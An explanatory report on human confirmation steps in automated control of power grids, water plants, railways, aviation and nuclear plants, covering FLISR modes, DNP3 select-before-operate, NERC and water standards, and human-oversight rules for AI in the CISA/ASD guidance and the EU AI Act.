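# Human confirmation of automated actions in power grids, water and transport, and why operators remove it under pressure

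## Consent, veto and override in automated control

A confirmation layer is a step at which an automated system must wait for a person's approval before it acts. Companies that run power grids, water works and transport build such steps into the software that opens switches, starts pumps or moves vehicles. The software proposes an action, and someone in a control room decides whether it happens. Approval takes time, so during a power outage the company has a reason to shorten the step or drop it. Money adds to the pressure, because in many US states utilities' financial incentives depend partly on their outage statistics, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). Most of this automation is conventional, meaning it uses fixed rules, thresholds and physical calculations. Machine learning,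 in which a system derives its behaviour from data, is used mainly in driverless cars.

### One fault on a local line

Suppose a feeder carries power from a substation to a few thousand homes. It has an automatic switch called a recloser at the substation end, then three remotely controlled switches, numbered 1 to 3, further along the line. A tie switch at the far end, normally open, can connect the feeder to a neighbouring one. A tree falls on the line between switches 1 and 2. The recloser cuts the power, tries a few times to restore it in case the tree has dropped clear, and then locks open. Every home on the feeder now has no power, although only one section is damaged.

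FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) is software that finds a fault on a local power line and reroutes supply around it. The surge of current passed through the recloser and switch 1 on its way to the tree, but not through switch 2, so the fault must lie between the two switches. FLISR opens both to isolate the damaged stretch. It then closes the tie switch, which supplies the homes beyond switch 2 from the neighbouring line. The recloser can close again to supply the homes before switch 1. Only the homes between the two switches have to wait for the repair crew. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, FLISR usually takes under a minute if it acts alone, and five minutes or more if a control-room operator validates the plan first.

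Oracle sells control-room software to utilities, and its *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2012, revised in 2021) sets out the sequence in far more detail. Much of the sequence consists of checks made before any plan exists. The software ignores an outage if the device opens and immediately closes again. It requests fresh readings from equipment further down the line, waits a set time for them, and then checks a second time that the recloser has locked open and the line is still dead. Next it calculates how much current each line would carry after the switching, using the loads from just before the fault. If several plans would work, it prefers a neighbouring line that has the capacity, is fed from the same substation and has no customers' generators on it. If more than one line qualifies, it chooses the plan that leaves the most spare capacity. Oracle describes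 rules, a model of the network and electrical calculations, but no machine learning.

### The same fault in different modes

What happens to the finished plan depends on a setting. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* defines the choices.

In disabled mode there is no plan. The operator reads the alarms and works out the switching unaided, as operators did before FLISR existed.

In manual mode, the software draws up a switching plan for the operator to review. The operator can accept it, pick an alternative, or edit it, for instance to add safety tags that warn against operating a piece of equipment. The software switches nothing until the operator gives the command, either for the whole plan or for one step at a time.

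In automatic mode the software draws up the plan and carries it out.

Restore-only mode applies to a single line. FLISR does not restore that line if a tree falls on it, but may still use its supply to restore a neighboring line.

Suppose the tree falls on a hot evening, when the neighbouring line is already close to its limit, and the software calculates that the extra homes would overload it. Depending on its configuration, the software first tries to spread the load over further lines. If the overload remains, the event is "demoted" to manual, in Oracle's term, and the operator must review the plan before authorising it. The same thing happens if the software finds a safety tag or another recorded obstacle in the area, and it can happen if voltage readings are missing. Automatic mode therefore still requires human confirmation, but only when the software detects a problem like these.

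This design is sensible, but the calculation that decides whether a person should review the plan uses the same network model and readings as the plan itself. An overload that the model predicts will therefore trigger a review, but a repair crew whose tag nobody entered or a switch that the model shows in the wrong place will not.

Oracle's software also prevents operators from approving FLISR actions during load shedding, when some customers are deliberately cut off to save the rest of the grid. While a load-shedding signal is active, the software disables FLISR everywhere, and staff cannot return it to manual or automatic mode until the signal clears. The likely reason is that FLISR would otherwise reconnect the customers who had just been cut off.

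### What silence means

These modes differ in many details, but one test separates them well: what happens if the person does not respond?

| Arrangement | If the person stays silent | In the example of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The system does nothing | Manual mode: the plan waits on the screen |
| Veto | The system acts once the time is up | An imagined mode that shows the plan for sixty seconds and then switches |
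| Override | The action already under way continues | Automatic mode, with an abort button |
| Monitoring | The system carries on regardless | The operator reads the status column and the report |
| Manual fallback | No automated action is pending | Disabled mode: the operator does the switching |

A system that requires consent acts only if a person approves the action, while a system subject to a veto acts unless a person rejects the action in time. An override lets a person stop or reverse an automated action already under way.

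Oracle's abort button shows why override and veto need separate names. An operator can press it at any point while the software is working, and the software then stops as soon as it can. Pressing it before the first switch moves has the effect of a veto, but automatic mode does not pause with the finished plan on the screen to give anyone time to object. The whole job takes under a minute, so most aborts would probably come after some of the switches had moved. Those switches stay where they are until someone commands them back.

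Monitoring tells a person what an automated system is doing but gives them no say in it. It can lead to an override if the person also has a way to intervene, but many people watch systems that they could not stop in time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation was creating more and more of these jobs, with very high responsibility and very little to do. A manual fallback serves a different purpose, which is to let people run the equipment by hand once the automation has failed or someone has turned it off. A utility can have an excellent fallback and no confirmation layer, because being able to operate a switch by hand does not let anyone approve or block a switching action that the software is about to take.

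The distinction between consent and veto appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to report. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is consent. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it, which is a veto. At level 7 it does the job and reports afterwards.

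In aviation, Charles Billings of NASA wrote of "management by consent" and "management by exception", and much of the later literature uses his terms. The Airbus A320 was an early example of management by consent, because its flight computer would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings liked the principle because it kept pilots aware of what the aircraft was about to do. But he recognised that consent is meaningful only if the pilot knows what he is consenting to, and that a pilot who must press the same button on every flight may come to press it without thinking.

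Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan himself said in 2018 he had never meant the ten levels as "a prescription for designing automation", and that he objected to the US road-safety regulator's similar categories for automated vehicles. The feeder with the tree on it shows part of the difficulty with such levels. The recloser at its head acts without approval, while FLISR in automatic mode acts alone on an ordinary evening but needs consent on a hot one. No single level describes that line, so a company that says its grid runs "at level 5" has told the public little. It would be more useful to say which actions wait for a person, and under what conditions.

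### SCADA and the speeds of a grid

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) connects the software to the switches and lets a control room monitor and command remote equipment. It is part of operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. In the example, SCADA reports that the recloser has opened, collects fresh readings when FLISR requests them, sends the switching commands to the line, and reports whether each switch carried out its command. If a switch does not respond, Oracle's software can resend the command a set number of times before it records a failure, and it abandons a plan that takes too long.

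The confirmation layer sits at one point, after the plan is made and before the first command goes out. SCADA carries the same commands whether or not a person has approved them. This makes the layer easy to install and just as easy to remove, because no one has to visit a substation or replace a switch.

FLISR is one of several kinds of grid automation, which work at very different speeds. Protective relays are the fastest. They disconnect faulty equipment within fractions of a second, without human confirmation, and on high-voltage lines the relay and its circuit breaker typically finish in around a tenth of a second. Automatic balancing is slower. Generation must match consumption continuously, so when a power station drops out, controls on the remaining generators begin to raise their output within seconds. Human operators take minutes to read alarms, telephone power stations and repair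 crews, compare plans and order switching.

The time budget for a protective relay, meaning the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment after which action no longer helps, is too short for human approval, and nobody seriously proposes requiring it. A live wire on the ground can kill, and a short circuit can drive many times the normal current through a line and wreck a transformer within a second or so. An operator needs longer than that just to notice an alarm, so a relay that waited for approval would give no protection. An unnecessary trip is also less harmful than a missed one, because it usually causes an outage that someone can repair, while a relay that fails to trip may let equipment burn or a passer-by die.

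People still decide how relays behave, but they do it beforehand. Engineers choose the current at which a relay should act and how long it should wait, test the relay, and approve the rule it will apply to each fault. Automatic balancing works in much the same way.

Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) operates at a speed between the fast automatic layers and the human one. The relay has already de-energized the line, so waiting another five minutes for approval seldom destroys anything, but it does leave people without power. FLISR can work at this speed with or without operator approval, so utilities can disagree about whether to require it, and it is worth measuring what they gain by dropping it.

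### Weakening a layer without deleting it

A company can make a confirmation layer largely ineffective in at least five ways without formally removing it.

- Consent can become a veto. The screen, the plan and the operator stay the same, and only the meaning of silence changes. An operator who was on the telephone to a repair crew used to hold up the switching. After the change, the same telephone call lets it through.

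- The system can wait for approval in fewer cases. Oracle's automatic mode brings in the operator when it predicts an overload, so whoever sets the overload limit also sets how often that happens. Oracle lists adjustable thresholds for transformers and a rule for ignoring a missing fault indicator. It also lists, without explanation, a rule named FLISR_AUTO_EXECUTE_WITH_VIOLATIONS, which sounds like permission to carry out a plan despite the predicted overload. The same lever exists in Waymo's driverless cars, which do use machine learning and refer some situations to remote staff. Fewer questions need not be a bad thing, since an operator who gets three in a shift may read them more carefully than one who gets sixty.

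- One approval can cover many actions. An operator who releases the switching steps singly can look at the line after each one, and an operator who releases the whole list cannot. Automatic mode stretches this much further, because choosing it amounts to approving every future plan that raises no objection. Oracle's software has one mode for the whole system and another for each line, and the more restrictive of the two applies. If the system is in manual mode and two hundred lines are individually in automatic, all two hundred wait for a person. Changing the one system setting releases them together.

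- Fewer people can do the approving. Suppose a storm brings down twelve lines at once and each plan needs five minutes of an operator's attention. Three operators clear the queue in twenty minutes. One operator needs an hour, or else spends less than two minutes on each plan to keep up with what three used to do. The written procedure is the same in either case.

- The operator can get less time to answer. A deadline on consent needs a rule for what follows when it passes. If the plan lapses, the homes stay dark; if the plan goes ahead, the deadline has turned consent into a veto. Under a veto the length of the window is most of the protection. Ten seconds may be enough to press a stop button, but hardly to open the map and find out whether a crew is working on the line.

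Some of these changes are much easier for outsiders to spot than others. An inspector who reads the operating procedure should notice a switch from consent to veto. Changes to thresholds appear in configuration files, which fewer people read, and changes to staffing appear in rosters. Only the logs show how long operators spend on a plan before they approve it, if the company keeps logs.

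## What rules and equipment require in grids, water and transport

On many grids, commands to a switch go out in pairs, the second repeating the first, and often a computer sends both. An inspector reading even a complete log could easily mistake the second command for an operator's approval.

### Select before operate

The pairs come from select-before-operate, an optional procedure in two widely used protocols, DNP3 and IEC 61850. These protocols set the rules for messages between a control room's computer and the equipment it commands. Electric and water companies are the main users of DNP3, according to the DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005). In DNP3, the control room's computer is called the "master" and the computer beside the equipment is called the "outstation".

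With the simpler option, direct operate, the master sends one message and the outstation acts on it. Select-before-operate takes two. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations*, a manual for a program that sends such commands, describes the exchange. For switch 2 on the feeder where the tree fell, it would run like this:

1. The master sends a "select" message containing everything the outstation would need to open switch 2.
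2. The outstation arms that output, starts a timer and sends the same content back in the same order. The switch does not move.
3. The master compares the reply with what it sent, and goes no further if the two differ.
4. If they are identical, the master sends the content again, this time as an "operate" command.
5. The outstation compares the operate command with the earlier select. If they match and the timer has not run out, it opens the switch and sends a confirmation.

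*DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings*, which covers a series of GE protective relays, gives the timer as ten seconds. An operate command has no effect if it arrives later than that or without a matching select.

DNP3 already attaches an error-checking code to every 16 bytes of data, so most messages garbled on a noisy radio link never reach the switch. The extra exchange guards against those that get past this check, and against stray commands from faulty software.

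But if the operator means to open switch 2 and clicks on switch 3, the master sends a select for switch 3, the outstation returns it unchanged, the copies match, and switch 3 opens. Select-before-operate confirms only that the outstation received the command the master sent, not that the command was right, so it also misses errors in the plan itself.

Select-before-operate does not need a person either. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3.selectOperateBinary* documents a function that performs both steps in one line of code, and one of its examples switches three outputs at once. The software blocks the function for workstation users who lack the right permission, but not for a script on the central server. FLISR in automatic mode could send every command by select-before-operate and still have no confirmation layer.

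Some control-room screens require a person to confirm between the select and operate steps. The operator's first click sends the select command, a box appears with the name of the switch, and a second click sends the operate command. The operator has a few seconds to notice a wrong name, which is a real but very small form of consent. This confirmation is part of the screen's design, and the messages sent to the equipment look the same with or without it.

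Companies can also skip the procedure. Software Toolbox's program uses direct operate by default because it reduces traffic, although the manual warns that the reply to a direct command does not guarantee that the equipment carried it out. The DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Intelligent Electronic Device (IED) Certification Procedure* (2022) tests the two options separately.

IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in substations, also reserves a breaker for the computer that selects it until the command ends or the time runs out, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*. This prevents two control rooms, or an operator and an automatic program, from commanding the same breaker at once.

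The standard also has a setting called "enhanced security". NettedAutomation (2015) complained that people mistake this for cyber security, and passed on a switchgear expert's suggestion to rename it "Control with Confirmed Feedback". According to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*, the device monitors the equipment after the command and ends the sequence with a further message reporting whether the control succeeded, for example whether a breaker moved. The standard does not cover whether the command was sensible.

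One of the reasons for refusal in Software Toolbox's manual depends on a person. An outstation rejects remote commands while its Local/Remote switch is set to Local. A technician who sets the switch to Local before working on a breaker blocks remote commands from both the operator and the automatic software. Unlike the approval setting in FLISR, the switch generally stays there until someone goes to the equipment and turns it back.

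### What NERC leaves to machines

The protocols do not specify who decides, so any requirement for a human decision has to come from elsewhere. For the high-voltage grid in North America, the main source is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose standards are mandatory in the United States and backed by fines. The standards apply to conventional automation but mostly do not cover local feeders, so they usually do not apply when a utility puts FLISR into automatic mode.

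NERC's standard PRC-006 covers under-frequency load shedding. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls whenever customers draw more power than the generators supply. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their own machinery, which makes the shortage worse. PRC-006 requires planners to design for an isolated part of the grid that is short of generation by up to 25 percent of its load. Utilities must then provide automatic tripping, in which relays measure the frequency locally and cut off blocks of customers one after another. The first block is commonly set to trip between 59 and 59.5 hertz.

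A rough calculation shows why nobody waits for approval here. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

60 × shortage ÷ (2 × *H*) hertz per second,

where the shortage is a fraction of the load and *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could carry that load. With a shortage of 0.25 and an *H* of 4 seconds, the frequency falls by almost 2 hertz per second. It passes 59.5 after about a quarter of a second. Other effects slow the fall a little later on, but no operator could read an alarm in that time.

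Remedial action schemes are also automatic by NERC's definition. Engineers choose in advance which conditions a scheme detects and how it responds. For instance, if two of the three lines out of a region with many power stations trip, the scheme might immediately disconnect some generators to keep the third line from failing.

People approve these schemes before they go into service. Standard PRC-012 requires the owner to submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area, and to resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. Planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years. If it operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner must analyse what happened. As with protective relays, the approval covers the rule, and nobody has to review an individual action before the scheme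 takes it.

Operators may shed load manually when a region runs short of generation but the frequency still holds, as can happen on a very hot or very cold day. They then have minutes, and sometimes hours, to act. NERC's EOP-011 requires transmission operators to have plans for operator-controlled load shedding that they can carry out fast enough to deal with the emergency. Software may pick the feeders and rotate the outages among them, but a person decides whether to begin and how much load to cut.

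EOP-011 also requires these plans to minimize overlap with automatic load shedding. Suppose a utility lists the same feeders for both manual and automatic shedding, and its operator disconnects them by hand. If a large power station then fails and the frequency drops, the relays will trip feeders that are already disconnected, which gives the grid no relief.

Operators must have the authority to act. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable, by its own actions or by instructing others. Anyone who receives such an instruction must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. PER-003 requires certified staff in the control room.

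Spoken instructions have a check similar to select-before-operate in DNP3. Under COM-002, a person who receives an instruction by telephone in an emergency repeats it, and the person who gave it confirms that the repetition is correct. Like the DNP3 check, this catches communication errors, such as a misheard number, but not bad decisions. However, the person receiving the instruction is a trained operator who can refuse it on safety grounds, while an outstation can only apply the limits engineers have built into it.

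### Water plants that may stop but not restart

The clearest rule concerns drinking water. Health and environmental officials from ten US states and Ontario wrote the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), which engineers call the Ten States Standards. Under these standards, plants that use river or lake water need full-time operators unless the authorities have approved an automation plan. A policy statement in the same volume lists what the plan must contain.

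Its second item requires automatic shutdown on every major alarm and prohibits automatic startup afterward, so a person has to restart the plant. On minor alarms, the control system must be able to respond and make adjustments by itself.

The likely reason is that an alarm can clear while its cause remains. If a filter has let cloudy water through, a sensor may read normal again as soon as the flow stops. A plant that restarted on that reading would send the next batch of badly filtered water to its customers, who would not see the germs in it. A person can check the filter before the plant restarts.

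However, the wording forbids only *automated* startup and does not require anyone to inspect the plant before a restart. The same statement calls for a certified operator on standby who can run the plant remotely and is within reasonable reach of it, and for a certified operator to visit at least once a day. An operator who restarts the plant from a laptop at home, without inspecting anything, seems to satisfy the rule, even though the restart may involve little human judgement.

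The other gap concerns the word "major". The statement leaves each plant's engineering report to describe which conditions trigger a shutdown. If a plant's engineers classify a failing chemical pump as a minor alarm, they remove the manual restart for that failure without any change to the rule. The State of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Administrative Code* names specific conditions, such as station flooding, chemical feeder failure, intrusion and power failure. Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* accepts equipment that automatically shuts down a treatment process, whatever the cause, as long as the restart is manual.

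Several other items in the board's statement make it safe for the plant to shut itself down. The town still needs water while the plant is down, so the plan must provide enough treated water in storage to cover demand. The control system needs a backup battery, and all equipment must be capable of manual operation. The plant may run unattended only after a demonstration of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty throughout, shows that the procedures and alarms work. The owner pays for the tanks, the batteries and the months of staffing an automated plant.

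How far these requirements bind a plant depends on the state. The board says that legal authority varies and that users must adapt its standards accordingly. In March 2024, New York's health regulations included the 2012 edition as an appendix, according to the New York Department of Health's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* lists the 2022 edition as current.

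With dam gates, the people at risk are often outside the plant. An operator many miles away can open a gate and raise the river around an angler standing in it. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's dam safety regulations require the owners of hydropower dams to install signs, lights, sirens, barriers or other devices where these are reasonably necessary to warn the public of changes in flow. The commission's regional engineer judges whether the devices are sufficient.

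That rule is about warning people. It does not require the operator to check a camera before opening a gate remotely, or to have someone standing beside it, although an individual licence or an owner's procedures may. The omission matters most if the gate is automatic. A siren can warn an angler to leave the water, but it cannot confirm that he has left. If he did not hear it, the gate will be kept closed for him only if a person sees him or an instrument detects him.

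### Who lets the train and the aircraft go

Railways have used something like the water-plant rule for much longer. A current example is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which is conventional automation. Under ETCS, a train needs a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. If the train passes that point without a new authority, the onboard computer "trips" it, applying the emergency brake until it stops.

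The driver then has to acknowledge the trip. Under the European Union's rules for railway operation, Implementing Regulation 2019/773, the driver must also report to the signaller and may continue only with the signaller's authorisation. The rules provide a standard instruction for this authorisation. The signaller has information the driver lacks, and can find out whether another train occupies the track ahead and whether the stopped train has run over points set the wrong way.

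Protection here depends on both equipment and procedure. The brake acts whether or not the driver agrees, and the onboard computer records the acknowledgement. The driver and signaller must also speak to each other, but this protects the train only if both take the conversation seriously.

Air traffic control works the other way round, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait. Controllers at the US Federal Aviation Administration use software that projects flight paths and flags pairs of aircraft that may come too close. They can also test a new route with it. The agency's handbook for controllers, Order JO 7110.65, makes the controller responsible for evaluating each alert and taking appropriate action. If a new route looks better, the controller, not the software, issues it as a clearance.

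Federal regulations require pilots to follow the clearances they have obtained, but a pilot who thinks a clearance would endanger the aircraft is expected to ask for a different one. A route suggested by a computer therefore has to be accepted first by the controller, who knows about the other traffic, and then by the pilot, who can see thunderstorms.

As an exception, the same regulations let a pilot depart from a clearance to follow an instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried by airliners. If two aircraft are on course to collide, TCAS directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. By then a collision may be only 15 to 35 seconds away, which is too little time to consult a controller. A pilot normally still flies the manoeuvre. As on the grid, fewer people take part when there is less time.

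### Stopping automatically, restarting by hand

The water plant and the train suggest a simple rule that machines may move a system into its safe state automatically, but a person must approve leaving it. There is good reason for this, because an unnecessary stop interrupts some service, while a mistaken restart can poison a town or cause a rear-end train collision. A reading outside its limits also gives the machine most of the information it needs to stop. To restart safely, someone has to know why the reading went wrong, which the instruments may not show.

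The rule also fits many practices beyond the two cases. US workplace safety rules require employers to disable automatic reclosing on a live power line, wherever the equipment allows it, before crews start certain kinds of work on the line by hand. If a worker's mistake then causes a fault, the line shuts off and stays off.

Yet the recloser itself is a problem for the rule, because it restores power without an operator's approval. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, and if an operator had to approve every reclosing, the brief interruptions from these faults would become sustained outages.

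Utilities in fire-prone parts of the western United States let reclosers work normally for much of the year, but disable automatic reclosing on some lines when the vegetation is dry, since re-energising a broken wire could start a fire. If one of those lines trips, a crew patrols it before anyone restores power. This is a sensible compromise because a mistaken restart can do more damage in dry conditions, even when the device and the fault are the same.

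Illinois makes a similar distinction for water treatment. The section that requires a manual restart also says that automatic startup "must be allowed" at plants that treat only groundwater, in processes not exposed to contamination. Water from a deep well, treated in closed vessels, is much less likely than river water to carry germs into the system during a faulty restart. Requiring someone to drive out to a small iron-removal plant each time the pump cycles would add a lot of work but very little safety.

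For some equipment, the safe state is running. Fire pumps in tall buildings start by themselves when the pressure in the sprinkler pipes falls, and many are wired so that only a person can stop them. Controls that required a person to start such a pump but let it stop automatically would be very dangerous.

The rule still seems to fit these cases if we base it on how much harm an error would do. Automation can be trusted with actions that do little harm when taken by mistake, and a person should approve those that do a lot. In many plants, stopping is the first kind of action and starting is the second.

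Even the modified rule gives no answer when every available state hurts someone. Cutting power to a neighbourhood is safe for the grid and for the lineman working on it, but dangerous for a patient there who breathes with an electric ventilator. Hospitals in the United States have emergency generators that should supply their most essential circuits within ten seconds, but generators sometimes fail to start, and a patient at home may have only a battery. Leaving the power on can also endanger the patient, because if the grid collapses, everyone loses power, perhaps for days.

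An under-frequency relay measures frequency and trips a feeder, with no information about whether someone on that feeder depends on a ventilator. Human judgement enters only earlier, when engineers decide which feeders to put on the list, and utilities commonly try to keep hospitals off it. Recent versions of EOP-011 require shedding plans to limit the disconnection of critical loads, but those are loads the grid itself depends on, such as equipment that supplies gas to power stations. The decision to spare a hospital rests mostly with utilities and state regulators. Manual shedding leaves time for a telephone call and a second look at the list, which is a decent argument for keeping a person in charge of it.

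During a flood, keeping a dam's spillway gates closed may let water rise over the top and destroy the dam, but opening them may flood the town below. The federal regulations that require warnings also require the gates to be operable at all times, particularly in bad weather, when a remote operator is most likely to lose the connection. If a gate needs confirmation to open and the operator cannot be reached, it stays closed.

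### Rules written for AI

The rules described so far developed around conventional automation, whose behaviour engineers can predict from its settings. After an update, a machine-learning model may produce different results for the same range of inputs that an engineer tested last year. This weakens approval in advance, which under-frequency relays and remedial action schemes rely on, without enabling operators to respond any faster.

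In December 2025 CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, published guidance on AI in operational technology, together with other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties. It focuses on machine learning, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and AI agents, which can start actions on their own, but the agencies say that owners may also apply it to other logic-based automation.

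The guidance's central recommendation on human approval is to limit active control of infrastructure by AI "without a human in the loop", which falls short of a ban. It also leaves open whether the human must approve each action or can only veto it, so an owner who gave an operator thirty seconds to object to each action could plausibly claim to be following it.

The agencies distinguish passive systems, which only recommend, from active ones, which influence control directly. Recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedures for approving changes. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem may escalate before operators notice it. When an AI system is changing the control logic itself, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to prompt a person to intervene.

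Readings from other sensors are the most valuable item on that list. Oracle's check on its own switching plans can miss an error in the network model, but a separate thermometer or pressure gauge is unaffected by that error. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output using voltage or temperature readings and even their own senses.

It also says that any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that owners should set thresholds for doing so, such as a drop in the quality of the system's output. For fast processes, the return to traditional automation matters most. One of the agencies' reasons for keeping a human in the loop is that AI systems may not meet the strict timing that control equipment needs, but a person is slower still. If an AI system is too slow to protect a transformer, adding an operator will not help, and it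 makes sense to leave the job to a conventional relay.

Manual control works as a fallback only if staff can still operate the system by hand. The guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they would need during a failure, and that false alarms can distract and tire them. It therefore treats human involvement partly as practice for emergencies. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

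The agencies recommend giving each AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator could then tell from the logs whether an AI system had issued a pair of select and operate commands, but would still need the operator's screen records to learn whether anyone had approved them beforehand.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets binding requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Annex III, these include AI systems that serve as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

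Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it against other evidence. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

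Nothing in that list requires the system to wait for approval before it acts. A machine-learning version of FLISR that switched first and reported afterwards could comply if a competent operator was watching and had a working stop button. In this report's terms, the Act requires monitoring and override for infrastructure, but not consent. Bills in California have proposed mandatory human approval, a much stronger requirement.

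The same article of the Act does require human confirmation when an AI system identifies a person remotely from a face or another physical feature. The user generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such requirement for a substation or a pumping station. Given the rule for identification, the omission looks deliberate, and it is right for fast equipment. For slower decisions, such as whether to restart a water plant, it leaves a gap that rules like the Ten States Standards will have to fill.

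Oversight under Article 14 must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A regulator might therefore conclude that oversight of a slow and dangerous operation is effective only if the system waits for approval. The Act's text would support that reading but does not require it.

Stopping an automated system can itself be dangerous, as with the ventilator and the dam. Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which assumes that such a state exists. An operator who halts an AI system while it is rerouting power may leave a hospital without grid power. The provider would have to work out beforehand what the equipment does after the AI stops. The American and Australian advice about reverting to conventional control is more useful on this point than the Act.

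The Act's reach is also limited. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect physical integrity, health or safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. Software for restoring supply quickly might not fit that description. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in products covered by the separate European safety laws for railways and civil aviation, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors.

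None of these duties applies yet. The rules for systems listed in Annex III, including those in electricity, water and road traffic, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

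## Calculating when a confirmation step is worth its delay

Neither NERC's standards nor the AI Act settles whether a system like FLISR must wait for approval, so the company that runs it usually decides. To help it decide, the company can calculate whether a person can answer in time and, if so, whether the mistakes a person catches are worth the delay.

### Fitting a person into the time budget

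A response to a problem has five stages. Equipment detects the problem, a person notices the alarm, diagnoses the cause and decides what to do, and then people or machines carry out the decision. If the stages take longer in total than the time available, the approval comes too late, however good the operator is.

The figures below are invented, and all three cases assume conventional automation.

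| Stage | Closing a gas valve before an earthquake | Relieving an overloaded power line | Lowering a reservoir before a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour |
| Notice | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Diagnosis | 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Decision | 3 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
| Execution | 8 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 hours |
| Total | 29 seconds | 13 minutes | 9 hours 15 minutes |
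| Time budget | 18 seconds | 15 minutes | 12 hours |

Suppose an earthquake starts 70 kilometres from a gas valve. Its damaging waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach the valve after 20 seconds. Faster, weaker waves reach the nearest sensor after about 2 seconds, which leaves 18 seconds to act. Detecting the earthquake and closing the valve take 14 seconds, and nobody can notice, diagnose and decide in the remaining 4. The company therefore has to choose in advance between a valve that closes automatically and one that stays open. The choice is hard because, if the valve closes automatically, a false alarm could leave thousands of homes without gas until technicians have visited each one.

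For the power line, the budget depends on how bad the overload is. Current heats the wire, which stretches and sags, and a wire that sags far enough can touch a tree. Suppose the line was carrying 80 percent of its rated current when a neighbouring line tripped and pushed it to 115 percent. Heating rises with the square of the current, so a simple model gives the time until the wire reaches its temperature limit as

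*t* = *τ* × ln[(*i*₁² − *i*₀²) ÷ (*i*₁² − 1)],

where *i*₀ and *i*₁ are the currents before and after the trip, as fractions of the rating, and *τ* describes how slowly the wire warms. With *τ* at 20 minutes, the operator has 15 minutes and needs 13. If the current jumps to 150 percent instead, the same formula gives 5 minutes, and approval no longer fits. A utility could sensibly require consent for mild overloads on this line and leave severe ones to an automatic scheme.

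The reservoir has nearly three hours to spare even with human confirmation, which is enough to telephone the towns downstream before opening a gate. The main danger is that people use up that time waiting for a better forecast.

### The nuclear industry's thirty minutes

Nuclear regulators have worked out this test in detail. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out the principle that safety systems should start automatically in response to fast-acting faults, typically those that develop in under 30 minutes. Once the systems have started, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes".

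The guide turns this into a timeline that starts when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The plant's owner estimates how long the crew will take to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The owner may count on manual action only after that time or after 30 minutes, whichever is later. The crew must then finish early enough for the safety system to bring the plant to a safe condition.

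Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 8 to start a pump, and the pump must be running within 45 minutes. The crew would probably finish after 20 minutes, but the owner has to assume that it begins the pump task at minute 30 and finishes at minute 38, which is still within the limit. If the limit were 35 minutes, the same crew would be too late under that assumption, and a new plant would be expected to start the pump automatically.

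The 30-minute rule is a design principle meant to make owners install large enough automatic systems. It rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. People often take the rule to mean that operators need half an hour to think, but ONR says the figure is not based on any systematic analysis of the time they need. During the 30 minutes, operators may start a safety system themselves or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly.

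A confirmation layer on a fast safety system would break this rule, because the system would depend on a person's approval. The guide is more flexible about slower or simpler equipment. A crane driver may receive credit for reacting sooner, since he is already at the controls, the fault is obvious and the right response is always to stop. An operator with one clearly labelled overload alarm is somewhere between the crane driver and the reactor crew. Grid companies would do better to copy the timeline than the number 30.

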